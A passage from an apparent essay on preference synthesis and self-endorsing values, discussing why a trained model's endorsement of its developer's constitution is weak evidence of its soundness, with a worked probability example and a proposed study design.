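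In each of these cases the bias concerns answers, but a model can also approve of the values its developers trained into it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse them after careful reflection, which would be a kind of fixed point. But the constitution also says that Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the company has got things right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement. As discussed earlier, the approval then shares a cause with the values it supports.

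Anthropic wants to hear where Claude disagrees, and there is good reason to, since agreement from a model trained to agree is very weak evidence that a principle is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trained model would endorse a sound principle 99 per cent of the time and an unsound one 98 per cent of the time. If the designer starts out undecided, endorsement raises the probability that the principle is sound from 50 per cent to just over 50, while rejection lowers it to 33. Real rejections, however, may only show that the training was uneven.

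The woman's rule about tradition gains weight in the synthesis because it endorses itself, whereas Claude's approval of its constitution changes nothing by itself as long as Anthropic decides what the next version says. If a model helped to write that document, or graded its successor's answers against it, the model's approval would affect its successor's values.

No published study appears to have run a full preference synthesis on real people while keeping the self-endorsing loops, but the methods for a small one exist. Researchers could measure a person's starting weights with short questions, ask how much each value supports the others, and compute the result with and without self-endorsement. They could then phrase one of the values in several ways to see how much the weights change, and show the person what an AI would do under each version. Repeating the questions a month later would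 show whether the person's endorsements are stable enough for the calculation to be meaningful.
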